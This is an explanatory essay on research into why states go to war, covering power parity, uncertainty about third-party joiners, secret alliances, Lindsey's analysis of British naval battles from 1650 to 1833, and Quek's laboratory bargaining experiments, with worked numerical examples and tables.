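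### Do equals really fight more?

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger militarized disputes. It identifies the loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's power as it fights farther from home, as a neglected factor. Two states with equal CINC scores may be very unequal on the battlefield, and a much stronger state may lose most of its advantage by the time its forces arrive. Britain was far stronger than Argentina in 1982, but the Falklands are about 8,000 miles from Britain and a few hundred from Argentina.

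*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter in an online guide to conflict research, shows that the answer can appear to change with the design of the study. The first analysis covers 1816 to 2014 and treats each pair of states as two observations, one for each state as the possible initiator. Stronger states start more confrontations, which looks like evidence that imbalance is dangerous. The second analysis treats each pair as one observation and finds fewer confrontations between states with a larger imbalance. The author does not know why the results differ.

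The two analyses may not conflict. In the first, the coefficient for the logarithm of the power ratio is 0.084. A state with ten times its opponent's power therefore has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state facing an equal, and its opponent has about 18 percent lower odds. These effects nearly cancel out, so the pair's total risk is only about 2 percent higher than that of two equals. This design can show which side is more likely to start a fight, but it can hardly detect whether equal pairs fight more. The second analysis can, and it finds that they do, although the chapter calls the difference in risk negligible.

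The size of the states also complicates the comparison. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that preponderance may make a pair more peaceful, but that larger and more powerful states have more ability and more reason to fight. The United States and the Soviet Union were more equal than the United States and Luxembourg, but they also had far more power between them. If the first pair had more disputes, a researcher who ignored total power might wrongly attribute the whole difference to parity. The researcher might instead underestimate any effect of parity when the unequal pair has more total power, as the United States and Luxembourg do compared with Luxembourg and Malta.

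*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (Gibler 2017) poses the most serious challenge to the parity finding. States tend to enter the international system in geographic clusters, and their relative capabilities change little afterwards. When an empire breaks up, for example, its former provinces may become neighbouring states of similar strength with unsettled borders. They are likely to have disputes, but not necessarily because they are evenly matched. Once Gibler accounted for how states had entered the system, the link between parity and disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. Gibler found no link between parity and wars.

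If that result is right, there is no general parity effect for ignorance to explain. Reed's variance effect could still hold, since parity might make conflict less predictable without making it more common. But shared origins could also produce that pattern. Because some empires left clear borders while others left disputes that lasted decades, conflict among the evenly matched states that succeeded them would be hard to predict from distance and power alone.

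### Other reasons equals might fight

If evenly matched states do fight somewhat more, one explanation is that the weaker side will resist only when the contest is fairly close. If each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting and B has a 0.1 chance of winning, B expects to gain nothing from war and will accept any offer. With an even chance, it expects 0.4 and can credibly refuse anything less. This difference exists even if neither state is hiding anything. But for equals to fight, something must still stop them from reaching a deal, so a close contest may explain only where disputes can occur.

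Power-transition theory, an older school in the study of war, emphasizes changes in the balance of power. In this theory, a dominant state has shaped the international order to suit itself, and a dissatisfied challenger becomes dangerous as it catches up. States of nearly equal power would then fight because one is overtaking the other. This explanation is close to a commitment problem, which can arise even when neither state is hiding anything from the other.

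Researchers could separate this explanation from ignorance by comparing equals whose relative power is stable with equals in the middle of a transition. If ignorance is the cause, both groups should fight more than unequal pairs, but if transitions are the cause, only the second group should. Gibler's finding that capabilities change little suggests that real transitions are uncommon, so they probably can't explain a difference in how often thousands of equal and unequal pairs fight. They could still explain a few very large wars, which barely affect an average over all pairs of states.

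States may also know less about each other because they expect to fight. In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori point out that states spend heavily on secrecy and often disagree about the balance of capabilities. States also pay to learn their own strength, as in the model by Gibilisco and colleagues. A government has more reason to spend money on either when it faces a serious rival than a neighbour it could easily defeat. Evenly matched states might then hold more private information because they were already likely to fight. The same selection problem affects secret alliances.

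The best evidence that ignorance makes evenly matched states fight more is still the finding by Bearce, Flanagan and Floros that alliances do most to prevent conflict between equally strong members. The case would be stronger if satellites were also found to prevent conflict most between equally strong states, but too few states have owned them for a reliable comparison.

Balance-of-power theorists have long argued that evenly matched states fight less, because leaders are more careful when they can't tell who would win. These theorists and the scholars who blame parity for war usually compare only the two states in the dispute. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) explains Bas and Schub's objection that other countries may join in. Two states with identical armies are not evenly matched if a great power is sure to help one of them.

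## Does uncertainty about who would win make states more cautious?

Uncertainty about who would win seems to make states more cautious, on average, when the doubt is about which other countries might join a war. Bas and Schub found fewer disputes when several states were strong enough to tip the result of a war. In the same year, they also linked secret allies to more disputes. These findings are compatible in principle, because both sides share uncertainty about the outcome, whereas only one side knows about a secret ally. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate because both depend on what third countries would do.

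### Why possible joiners might keep the peace

If one state has most of the power in a region, it can be confident of beating a weaker neighbour, because no outsider is strong enough to change the result. If several states are about equally strong, any of them could turn a likely victory into a defeat. An attacker then has to guess whether each outsider will join and on which side, which gives 27 possible combinations for three outsiders and 59,049 for ten. According to Chicago Policy Review, Bas and Schub expect states to be cautious in these conditions because outsiders' reactions are hard to estimate and such a war is likely to be expensive.

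In the bargaining model, shared uncertainty about who would win doesn't by itself make a deal easier to reach. It can prevent wars only if it makes states more willing to settle, and that requires an assumption about how they feel about uncertainty or how destructive they expect a larger war to be.

### Measuring uncertainty in a group of states

Bas and Schub's measure works for any group of states, from three neighbours to the whole world. It gives powerful states more weight, and it is highest when all the states are equally powerful. The following calculation is a simplified illustration, not their formula.

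Take three states whose shares of power add up to 1. For each pair, assume that the third state is equally likely to join either side or stay out. Work out one side's share of the forces in each case and average the three shares to get its chance of winning, p. The uncertainty for that pair is p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 when the odds are even. The uncertainty for the whole group is then

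U = Σ w p(1 − p) / Σ w,

where the sums run over all three pairs and w is the combined power of the pair.

| Power of A, B and C | A's chance against B if C joins B, stays out, or joins A | A's average chance | Uncertainty for A and B | Uncertainty for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
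| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

In the last row, A would probably beat either of the others. The outcome of a war between B and C would be very uncertain because it would depend on A. But B and C together have so little power that this pair adds little to the group's score. Without the weights, the score would be 0.16.

Earlier researchers used simpler stand-ins for outcome uncertainty, which Bas and Schub reject as "imprecise and theoretically inappropriate". The balance of forces between two states is misleading because it leaves out other states that could join the war. In the second row of the table, A has 82 percent of the forces in a war with C alone, but its chance of winning would fall to 0.45 if B joined C and rise to 0.90 if B joined A.

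Polarity, the number of leading powers in the system, doesn't show how unequal those powers are or how much the smaller states could add. The word can also refer to either the distribution of power or the pattern of alliances. The political scientist Wayman argued that wars should be smaller when two states hold most of the power, and more likely when alliances have formed two blocs. Correlations for the twentieth century supported both claims, but those for the nineteenth supported only the first.

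System concentration measures how unequally power is distributed among the leading states. The standard index is zero for both two equal states and five equal states, even though only the group of five has outsiders who could join a war and move A's chance of beating B from 0.2 to 0.8. Concentration would still rank the three groups in the table in the same order as U. The practical advantage of Bas and Schub's measure may be that researchers can calculate it for whichever states matter to a particular conflict.

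### Results for the world and for regions

Bas and Schub applied the measure to the whole international system and to five regions: Europe, the Americas, Asia (including Oceania), the Middle East (including North Africa), and the rest of Africa. For each possible conflict, the regional measure includes every state in the region, all the major powers, and any state bordering one of the two opponents.

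The study tested whether uncertainty about who would win was related to the chance that a new militarized dispute would begin and, separately, to the number of disputes that began each year. It accounted for distance, shared borders, types of government, existing alliances and whether the two states were rivals.

In a representative result, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 percent as system uncertainty rises from its 10th to its 90th percentile. The starting figure is far above the 2.7 percent yearly risk in the study of secret allies, so it presumably describes pairs of states that are especially likely to fight, such as neighbouring rivals. The odds of conflict fall by about 42 percent. The same change in odds would lower a 2.7 percent risk to about 1.6 percent, an effect similar in size to that of secret allies but in the opposite direction.

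The estimated fall in the yearly number of disputes is much larger, from about 11 to less than 1. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimate. If every pair's risk fell from 15.6 to 9.7 percent and the number of pairs stayed the same, the number of disputes would fall from 11 to about 7.

The growing number of states may explain some of the gap. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 states and almost 18,000 among 190. If uncertainty tended to be higher when there were fewer states, the effect of uncertainty estimated from yearly totals could include a difference caused by having fewer pairs, unless the model fully adjusted for their number. The result for individual pairs is less affected by this problem and is the better guide to the size of the effect.

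Even that result rests on less independent evidence than it appears to. System uncertainty has one value per year, shared by every pair of states, so the 199 years of militarized dispute records can supply at most 199 different values. Because the distribution of power usually changes slowly, the comparison is largely between eras. Wars also change the distribution of power. The United States had its exceptional share in 1945 partly because the Second World War had ruined its competitors. The following decades also brought the Cold War and dozens of new states with unsettled borders, and a statistical model could easily fail to separate the effects of either from those of concentrated power.

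Regional uncertainty should provide a better test, because it can differ between Europe and the Americas in the same year. The regional results agree with the system-level ones but are less consistent. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of regional uncertainty cuts the expected number of disputes in a region to about a quarter. But in some models, regional uncertainty has no statistically significant link with the *probability* of a dispute. Chicago Policy Review suspects that those models were misspecified. That is possible, but the non-significant results could also mean that the system-level result partly reflects differences between eras.

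### Can both findings about uncertainty be right?

In the bargaining model, states A and B can agree on the odds of winning a war even if both think that C might help either of them. But if C has secretly promised to help B, they will disagree about the odds.

But an outsider strong enough to create shared doubt is also a valuable secret ally. Suppose C has secretly promised to help B in the first group in the table, where all three states are equal. B puts its chance of winning at 0.67. If A expects C to stay out, it puts its own chance at 0.50, so the two estimates add up to 1.17. In the second group, where C's share of capabilities is only 0.10, they would add up to 1.05. A secret promise can therefore cause the most optimism in the groups that are most uncertain by Bas and Schub's measure.

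The overall fall in disputes may therefore combine a larger effect that reduces disputes with a smaller one that increases them. Secret alliances were rare enough for the first effect to outweigh the second. Where there is a secret ally, the two could roughly cancel out, because a 42 percent reduction in the odds and a 62 percent increase would together leave the odds about 6 percent lower. This assumes that the two estimates are independent and apply to the same pairs of states, which nobody has established.

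Bas and Schub's measures of optimism and outcome uncertainty also overlap, because both use CINC scores. The correction for suspected secret allies makes the sum of the two states' estimates lower when outsiders have more power. If pairs surrounded by powerful outsiders had fewer disputes for any reason, a researcher could read this as evidence both that low optimism prevents conflict and that outcome uncertainty does. The overlap matters most for regional uncertainty, because system uncertainty is the same for every pair in a given year. The yes-or-no measure of optimism is less affected because it picks out pairs with a strong secret ally.

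Including both measures in one model would directly test the distinction between shared and private uncertainty. If the distinction is right, secret allies should still be associated with more disputes among pairs of states with the same level of outcome uncertainty, and outcome uncertainty should still be associated with fewer disputes among pairs without secret allies.

Shared uncertainty can also be dangerous if states must make a deal before the uncertainty is resolved. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, modeled this with a government and a rebel group. The government proposes a division of the country's resources, a random shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, and either side can accept the division or fight. Both sides see the shock, and neither is risk-averse.

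Suppose the two sides start with even odds and each would lose 0.1 of what they are dividing by fighting. If the shock can change the rebels' chance of winning by only 0.05 in either direction, the government can offer them 0.45. The rebels will accept even if they become stronger, and the government will have no reason to attack if they become weaker. If the shock can change their chance by 0.2, the stronger side will then want at least 0.6. No division gives both sides 0.6, so under any proposal, one side will want to fight after some shocks. In Taylor's full model, the government may risk war even when a division exists that would guarantee peace.

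The sides could avoid this war by renegotiating after the shock, so Taylor's result applies best where bargaining is slow or difficult. States can usually keep talking, but they can't easily revise treaties and borders each time a third country changes its plans. States that base an agreement on the current balance of power may then face a commitment problem. Uncertainty about who would win is therefore least likely to lead to war when states can adjust their agreements as they learn who would join.

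### Why would uncertain states be cautious?

Risk aversion is the simplest explanation. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The winner of a war gets 0.8 after costs and the loser gets nothing. Each side values an amount by its square root, so a small gain matters more to a state with nothing than to one with a lot. At even odds, each side would accept a guaranteed 0.2 instead of fighting, so the range of deals both prefer to war is 0.6 wide. If one side has a 0.9 chance of winning, the range is only 0.34 wide. For risk-neutral states, it is 0.2 wide in both cases. A wider range doesn't guarantee peace, but it makes private information less likely to prevent a deal.

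Chicago Policy Review interprets the results as aversion to *ambiguity*, a stronger dislike of gambles when the odds are unknown. A's average chance against B is 0.50 in the first two groups in the table, so a state averse only to risk should treat those wars alike. A state averse to ambiguity will fear war more among the three equals, where its chance could be as low as 0.33. If each side plans for the worst case and loses 0.1 by fighting, the range of deals both prefer to war is 0.53 wide among the equals and 0.30 in the second group.

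States could also be cautious because they expect a bigger war, whatever their attitude to uncertainty. In the worked example from the first section, A gambles on a low offer if it thinks the probability that B is strong is below 0.6. If the chance that other states will join doubles each side's expected costs from 0.1 to 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.43, even if nothing else about A changes.

Bas and Schub's results show more about the pattern of caution than about the reason for it, because strong potential joiners make the odds less clear and the likely war bigger at the same time. Researchers could separate ambiguity from expected cost by looking at cases where a powerful outsider has publicly and credibly promised to join one side. The war would be large, but there would be little doubt about who would fight on each side. Both opponents should still be cautious if the reason is cost,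 but much of the caution should disappear if the reason is ambiguity.

*Risk preferences in future military leaders* found that a cohort of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were risk-averse on average. But the researchers asked about hypothetical choices, and junior officers don't decide whether a country goes to war. *A Preference for War* (Trager, 2024) found that leaders who want public approval may prefer to gamble when a deal would give their country less than a fair share. In those disputes, uncertainty about the result could make war more attractive than a certain but unfair settlement.

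Attitudes to risk were central to earlier research on uncertainty in the international system. The National Science Foundation, which funded some of that research, said scholars had long assumed, but rarely tested, that such uncertainty makes war *more* likely. In a 1992 study, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi asked instead whether the effect depends on leaders' attitudes to risk. They examined rivalries among nine great powers and measured these attitudes using prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They released the data in *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (1995).

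This design can detect effects that an average would hide. Suppose uncertainty lowers the risk of a dispute from 4 to 2 percent under cautious leaders and raises it from 4 to 6 percent under leaders who fear losing what they have. With equal numbers of each, a researcher who ignored the difference would find no effect. Bas and Schub's average would then depend on how many leaders of each kind were in office, and would be a poor guide to a crisis in which a government believed it was losing ground.

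In *The Escalation of Great Power Militarized Disputes*, Huth, Gelpi and Bennett (1993) tested hypotheses about 97 deterrence encounters between 1816 and 1984. They found considerable support for hypotheses about deterrence but none for those derived from structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power among states largely explains their behaviour. This gives some reason to doubt that system-wide uncertainty matters much once a confrontation is under way. But it doesn't contradict Bas and Schub, who studied how disputes begin. Their dataset, *Escalation of Great Power Disputes*, includes only cases in which one great power had already threatened force or prepared to use it and another had made a counterthreat. Uncertainty could have deterred many other challengers, who would then be missing from the data.

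Bas, Orsun and Schub (2018) also used the measure in *Accounting for Extra-Dyadic Sources of International Outcomes* to study alliances and the pursuit of nuclear weapons, and found that the distribution of power among other states consistently influenced both. This complicates the finding about disputes. If outcome uncertainty also changes which alliances states form, it may affect conflict partly through those alliances, and a model that holds alliances constant will miss that part of the effect.

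Uncertainty about who would win can make leaders cautious only if they notice it. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty about an opponent's military characteristics promotes peace when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often think their information is more precise than it is. Schub expects this error to be most common when a government leaves its senior diplomats out of the assessment or when its leader has no combat experience. Diplomats usually know more than other officials about what third countries intend, so a government that excludes them may overlook the uncertainty that Bas and Schub measure.

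## Can mutual optimism be tested without knowing what commanders believed?

Mutual optimism can be tested without knowing what commanders believed in at least one setting. If either commander could have avoided a battle but both chose to fight, the one with fewer guns probably knew of some other advantage, so the number of guns should predict the winner poorly. Lindsey found this pattern in British naval battles from 1650 to 1833. But the fleets in these battles lost so few ships that the pattern may have a simpler cause.

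### Why visible facts might not predict war

Lindsey was responding to a problem that Gartzke had described in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). Gartzke divides the facts of a crisis into those a state knows about its opponent and those it doesn't. The state has already adjusted its offer to everything it knows, so only what it doesn't know can explain why the offer fails. Gartzke compares the state to an archer who has allowed for everything that regularly affects the arrow, so that how far it misses depends on things the archer couldn't allow for. In a regression, the facts the state doesn't know end up in the error term, the part of the outcome that the measured factors don't explain.

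Gartzke argued that statistical models of conflict in effect predict peace, because they are good at identifying pairs of states that lack a motive or the means to fight. They should be much worse at identifying which crises become wars, and Gartzke expected the best such predictions to be right "about as often as random chance". Gartzke also saw a problem with case studies, because the same conditions will lead to war in one crisis and to a settlement in another. A historian who explains a single war by its circumstances may be explaining an outcome that was due to chance, and a peaceful crisis with the same circumstances wouldn't refute the explanation.

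Gartzke went too far in treating war and peace as equally likely. In Gartzke's example, two states with equal chances of victory are dividing $100. War costs A $20, and it costs B some amount between zero and $50 that only B knows. Gartzke has A make an offer that the average B would just accept, so half of all opponents fight. But A also loses by fighting, so it does better by offering more. If every cost in the range is equally likely, A should offer B $35. B then fights only if war would cost it less than $15, which happens 30 percent of the time. If B's cost is at most $40, the chance of war is 25 percent, and if it is at most $20, there is no war.

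A researcher who knows the range of costs can predict which groups of states will fight more often, even though nobody can say in advance which B will fight. Regressions estimate these differences between groups, so they are still useful even though Gartzke's argument limits what they can predict.

Gartzke also allowed for exceptions. Some pairs of states may be more uncertain about each other than others are, the kind of difference that Early and Gartzke later studied with satellites. Researchers may also know things that a rival didn't know at the time. Gartzke doubted that this would often be possible, but Bas and Schub did it using secret treaties. The argument also covers only wars caused by private information. Gartzke thought commitment problems rarely caused war, but if they often do, visible shifts in power could help predict war.

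### From who fights to who wins

Lindsey studied the outcomes of battles rather than which crises end in fighting. In the age of sail, an admiral who met an enemy fleet could usually fight or try to sail away. Sailing away gave the enemy nothing of value, because neither side wanted that particular stretch of sea. But escape was uncertain, because the fleets had similar ships, a chase could last for days, and a change in the wind could save the slower side.

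In Lindsey's model, each admiral knows the true strength of their own fleet but sees only the visible strength of the enemy's, mainly its guns. Admirals want to take many ships and lose few, so a battle is worth the difference between the two true strengths, less its cost. Fleet 1 then fights if

s₁ > E(s₂) + c₁ − r₁/w,

where s₁ is its own true strength, E(s₂) is the average strength of an enemy that looks like this one, c₁ is the cost of battle, r₁ is the cost of retreating, and w is its chance of winning a chase, whether it is trying to catch the enemy or to escape.

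Suppose fleet A looks as strong as 30 average ships, fleet B looks as strong as 20, and fighting has no costs. A fights if its true strength is above 20, but B fights only if its true strength is above 30. The weaker-looking fleet therefore fights only when it is much stronger than it looks.

A precise prediction also requires an assumption about how far true strength can differ from visible strength. Lindsey uses the distribution that assumes least beyond the average. For a quantity that can't be negative, this is the exponential distribution, in which most fleets are weaker than average and a few are far stronger. The average strength of the fleets above any threshold is then simply the threshold plus the original average. In the example, this gives the following results:

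| How the battle comes about | A's average true strength | B's average true strength |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks and B can't leave | 50 | 20 |
| B attacks and A can't leave | 30 | 50 |
| A catches B in a chase | 50 | 11 |
| B catches A in a chase | 9 | 50 |
| Both choose to fight | 50 | 50 |

When only one fleet can choose whether to fight, that fleet should usually win, and by a larger margin if it also looks stronger. In a chase, the pursuer has a large advantage. If the fleets are equally fast, A, the fleet that looks stronger, will be the pursuer in about four out of five chases that end in battle. Visible strength should therefore help to predict the winner in all these cases. But when both fleets choose to fight, they are equally strong on average, even though A looks 50% stronger than B.

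Exact equality depends on the exponential distribution. If each fleet's true strength could instead be anything within 80 percent of its visible strength, A and B would average 37 and 33 in the battles that both admirals chose, an advantage of 4 for A, compared with 10 if neither admiral had a choice. It is safer to predict that visible strength matters much less in these battles than in others.

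### Ninety-two battles

Lindsey collected British battles with at least four ships on each side, checked at least three sources for each, and ended up with 92. The French were the opponents in 52 and the Dutch in 22. Lindsey sorted the battles by whether each fleet could have left:

- In 38 battles, one fleet had no real choice. It was escorting a valuable convoy (17 battles), had no reasonable chance of escape (19) or was under orders to fight whatever the odds (2).
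- In 20 battles, one fleet fled and the other caught it.
- In 34 battles, which Lindsey calls mutual, both fleets chose to fight.

Lindsey also looked for evidence that admirals were free to avoid battle. English instructions from 1650 told commanders not to engage an enemy that outnumbered them unless they could see they had the advantage. Peter the Great ordered Russian commanders to avoid battle unless they were stronger by a third. At Beachy Head in 1690, the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones and wanted to withdraw, and a council of war agreed unanimously. The Queen ordered an attack, partly because the government feared unrest at home. The French won a crushing victory, and a court martial acquitted Torrington.

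Lindsey measured visible strength as each fleet's share of all the guns present, or its share of the ships when gun counts were missing. The main outcome is the share of the enemy's ships that a fleet sank or captured. In battles where only one fleet had a choice or was in pursuit, that fleet sank or captured, on balance, about 45 percent of its opponent's ships (95 percent interval, 34 to 56 percent).

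The next table compares these battles with the mutual ones. The last two rows follow from Lindsey's coefficients.

| | One-sided and chase battles | Mutual battles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of battles | 58 | 34 |
| Coefficient for share of guns | 1.48 | 0.13 |
| Extra share of enemy ships taken with 60 instead of 40 percent of the guns | 30 points | 3 points |
| Average share of ships lost by each side | 23% | 3–4% |

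The difference between the two coefficients is 1.35, with a standard error of 0.44, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When Lindsey also allowed British guns to be more effective than those of other navies, the estimates were 1.26 and 0.17, much the same pattern.

Poor data could also produce a weak relationship, so Lindsey needed the other 58 battles for comparison. The same kinds of records predict the results of those battles well, so the counts can't be worthless. Mistakes about which battles were mutual would make the difference Lindsey found between the two groups look smaller.

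But this check is incomplete, because an error of a given size weakens the measured relationship more when the fleets are more evenly matched. The standard errors suggest that the visible balance varied only about half as much in mutual battles as in the others. If errors in the gun counts weakened the relationship by 10 percent in the other battles, they would weaken it by about 30 percent in the mutual ones, which is too little to explain a fall from 1.48 to 0.13.

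### Would rational admirals have fought at all?

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism would never lead rational opponents to fight if either could avoid it. They illustrate this with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and say at the same moment whether they want to bet that theirs is higher. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee.

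Alice should not bet with a 4, because Bob would agree only with a 4 or more and she could at best tie. Bob reasons in the same way, so neither bets with a 4. Each then knows that the other would bet only with a 5 or a 6, which makes betting with a 5 a mistake too. Two players who bet only with a 6 will always tie and lose the fee, so nobody bets. In the same way, a state whose opponent is ready to fight should infer that it has overestimated its own chances, and settle.

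Slantchev and Tarar reply that a state can't decline a war as easily as Alice can decline a bet. Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can always choose a settlement, and that its terms don't depend on who chose it. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each of two states, and the settlement gives 0.8 to one and 0.2 to the other. The second state would rather fight, but the first can choose the settlement and the second must accept it. This keeps the peace even if neither state has private information, so inferences like Alice's can't be the reason. In a real crisis, the first state would have to offer at least 0.25 to avoid war. Fey and Ramsay defend the assumption as a way to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, not as a description of every crisis.

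Battles at sea fall between these two positions. As in Fey and Ramsay's model, an admiral could decline to fight without making the enemy an offer, but the enemy might chase and catch the fleeing fleet. Because of that possibility, the chain of inferences no longer holds. Alice's answer matters only if Bob also wants to bet, so she has to assume that Bob has a high number, whereas an admiral's choice matters whatever the enemy does. If a fleeing fleet is caught half the time, standing to fight raises the probability of battle from 50 to 100 percent against an enemy that wants one, and from zero to 50 percent against an enemy that wants to flee. Since the increase is the same, the admiral has no reason to assume that the enemy is unusually strong and need only compare their own fleet's strength with the enemy's average strength.

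This reasoning requires both admirals to choose at the same moment. If one admiral could still withdraw after seeing an outgunned enemy form up for battle, the enemy's confidence would give him good reason to reconsider.

Lindsey concludes that the admirals' optimism was rational, but the model can't distinguish a fully rational admiral from a naive one. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes naive players who know how strong their rivals tend to be but miss how a rival's strength affects the result. Suppose a state has resources of 10 and its rival is equally likely to have 10 or nothing. The winner of a war takes everything except 0.5 lost in the fighting, and the loser gets nothing. The state has a 50 percent chance of beating a rich rival and a 90 percent chance of beating a poor one. War is worth 9.15 to it on average, so it should stay at peace and keep its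 10. A naive state overlooks that the larger prize is harder to win, so it multiplies its average chance of winning, 70 percent, by the average prize, 14.5. It values war at 10.15 and prefers to fight.

In Lindsey's model, an admiral who learns nothing from the enemy's willingness to fight makes the same choices as one who reasons perfectly, because the best choice depends only on the enemy's average strength. The results are therefore evidence that admirals judged their own strength well, but not that they drew the right conclusions from what the enemy did.

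### How much can a missing relationship prove?

The coefficient of 0.13 for mutual battles is close to zero but very imprecise. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.9, so visible strength might have mattered a good deal. There is much stronger evidence that the two kinds of battle differ. Lindsey's published article makes this more careful claim, that visible strength was "substantially less predictive" in mutual battles. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles*.

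The low losses in mutual battles are a more serious problem. Each side lost only 3 or 4 percent of its ships on average, so there were few losses for the number of guns to predict. If guns mattered as much in mutual battles as in the others, in proportion to the losses, the coefficient would be only about 0.2, which the data can't distinguish from 0.13.

Hidden strength could explain the low losses too, if fleets that were really equal took few ships from each other. But losses would also be low if a fleet that could avoid a battle could also leave one it was losing. Panickssery notes in *Explaining British Naval Dominance During the Age of Sail* that the British tried to stay upwind of the enemy, while French theorists preferred the downwind side because it was easier to flee from. A French fleet downwind could start a battle and break it off before losing many ships, whether or not either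 side had hidden strength.

Lindsey also measured success on a five-point scale based on historians' verdicts, from a decisive British defeat to a decisive British victory. This scale depends less on captured ships, so it should help to separate these explanations. On it, visible strength again mattered less in mutual battles, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of the raw number of ships lost. Lindsey considers both measures less precise than the share of ships lost, and may be right. But the result is statistically significant only for the share of ships lost, which is also the measure that low losses affect most directly.

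Mutual battles are also more common than expected. If two fleets look equally strong and costs are negligible, Lindsey's model implies about 6 mutual battles for every 10 that follow a chase, but the data contain 17. Fleeing fleets may have escaped more often than the model allows, or admirals may have been under more pressure to fight. A court martial convicted Admiral Byng, who was executed in 1757, of failing to do his utmost against the enemy, and the sentence gave later commanders a reason not to hold back. Lindsey instead cites the execution as an example of the penalty for losing.

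Pressure to fight would not produce Lindsey's pattern by itself. Admirals who fought regardless of their strength would usually lose when they had fewer guns, so guns would predict the winner. If many British admirals felt such pressure, hidden strength is a less convincing explanation for the pattern, and low losses are a more convincing one.

### Are admirals like governments?

Lindsey argues that these battles resemble decisions about war, because senior commanders made them and much depended on the result. At least a third caused more than 1,000 casualties, and the French success at the Chesapeake in 1781 led to the British surrender that secured American independence. Studying encounters at sea also avoids some of the selection problem in studies of secret alliances. Most of these fleets belonged to countries already at war, so hostile intentions are unlikely to explain why some fought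 and others sailed away.

But a government in a crisis can't sail away. Backing down usually means giving something up, and the two sides can negotiate how much. Admirals had almost nothing to negotiate. A weaker fleet might have offered a few ships in return for safe passage for the rest, but nobody could have enforced the deal, and Lindsey knows of no case where it happened. The naval test therefore concerns the decision to fight when the alternative to fighting is fixed. It can't explain why two governments fail to find a better alternative, which is the puzzle Fearon set out to solve.

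Admirals also had a different reason to hide their strength, because an enemy that learned of a fleet's hidden advantages would try to escape. This made naval battle more like a trade than a crisis. Slantchev and Tarar point out that a strong player in a trade wants to look weak so that the other side will agree to it, while a strong state in a crisis wants its opponent to recognize its strength and make a better offer.

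Lindsey's prediction about winners doesn't carry over to wars either, as two versions of the bargaining example from the first section show. In both, war costs each side 0.1 and A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that B is weak. B's chance of winning is 0.1 if it is weak and 0.3 if it is strong in the first version, and 0.7 and 0.9 in the second. A makes the low offer in both, and only a strong B fights, so B wins 30 percent of the wars in the first version and 90 percent in the second. B's hidden strength causes all of these wars, but visible strength still predicts who wins because A has already adjusted its offer to B's visible strength.

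A finding that visible power predicts the winners of wars would therefore not count against the informational explanation.

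## What do laboratory games and declassified documents show?

In the laboratory, players fight far more often when the side that is growing stronger can go back on an agreement. Hiding each player's cost of war from the other makes little or no clear difference to how often they fight. Declassified American documents suggest that a government's certainty about an adversary is associated with peace when the evidence justifies that certainty and with conflict when it doesn't.

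Laboratory games and declassified documents give more direct evidence of beliefs than counts of allies or guns do. In the games, researchers randomly assign who knows what, which removes the selection problem, but the players are students bargaining over a few dollars. The documents record what officials told presidents during real crises, but they come from one country and contain little evidence of what its opponents believed.

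### A crisis over ten points

In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) had 70 Harvard students bargain in pairs over a prize of 10 points, playing the leaders of countries A and B. A demanded a share, and B accepted or went to war. If B accepted, A stated its demand again in a second stage, and B had the same choice. War cost each side 2 points. In the first stage, war split the prize equally, leaving each side with 3 points after costs. By the second stage A was stronger, and war would leave A with 5 points and B with 1.

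Quek randomly varied enforcement and what players knew about the costs of war. With enforcement, A's first demand was final, and without it A could ask for more in the second stage. About half the players knew both sides' costs. The others knew only their own, and Quek told them that the computer would draw their opponent's cost from the numbers 0 to 4. Everyone played five rounds with enforcement and five without, against changing opponents, and some played the enforced rounds first while others played them second.

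When both sides know the costs and the agreement is binding, A can demand 7 and leave B the 3 points that B could get by fighting. Without enforcement, B can foresee that A will later demand 9. B does better to fight at once for 3 points than to wait for 1. This is how often the players fought:

| | Both costs known | Opponent's cost unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement enforced | 17% | 23% |
| Agreement not enforced | 63% | 55% |

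The students behaved much as the theory of commitment problems predicts. When Quek removed enforcement halfway through, the rate of war jumped from 22 to 67 percent in a single round, and when Quek introduced it, the rate fell from 63 to 25 percent. Without enforcement, 89 percent of the wars came in the first stage, before A grew stronger. B was right to be suspicious, because after a peaceful first stage A went back on its offer 93 percent of the time.

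Some of the wars in games with enforcement were beginners' mistakes. In the early rounds, A often offered B exactly what war was worth to B, which gave B no reason to prefer peace. In the last three of the ten rounds, only 6 percent of games with enforcement ended in war.

### Why did hidden costs make so little difference?

Across all the games, players fought 39 percent of the time when they didn't know their opponent's cost and 40 percent when they did. Quek points out that, under the theory, war is certain without enforcement, but private information only creates a risk of war.

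The design also made a large effect unlikely. Every player's cost was 2, although the instructions said it was drawn at random. Quek did this to keep costs the same in every group, but it meant that no player ever met a tough opponent. With enforcement, an A that believes the instructions does best to offer B either 3 or 4 points, which are equally good for A on average. If the computer had drawn the costs at random, B would have refused an offer of 4 one time in five and an offer of 3 two times in five. A player whose cost is 2 gains nothing by refusing either. The bargaining model therefore predicts war in 20 to 40 percent of games with random costs, but in none of the games Quek ran.

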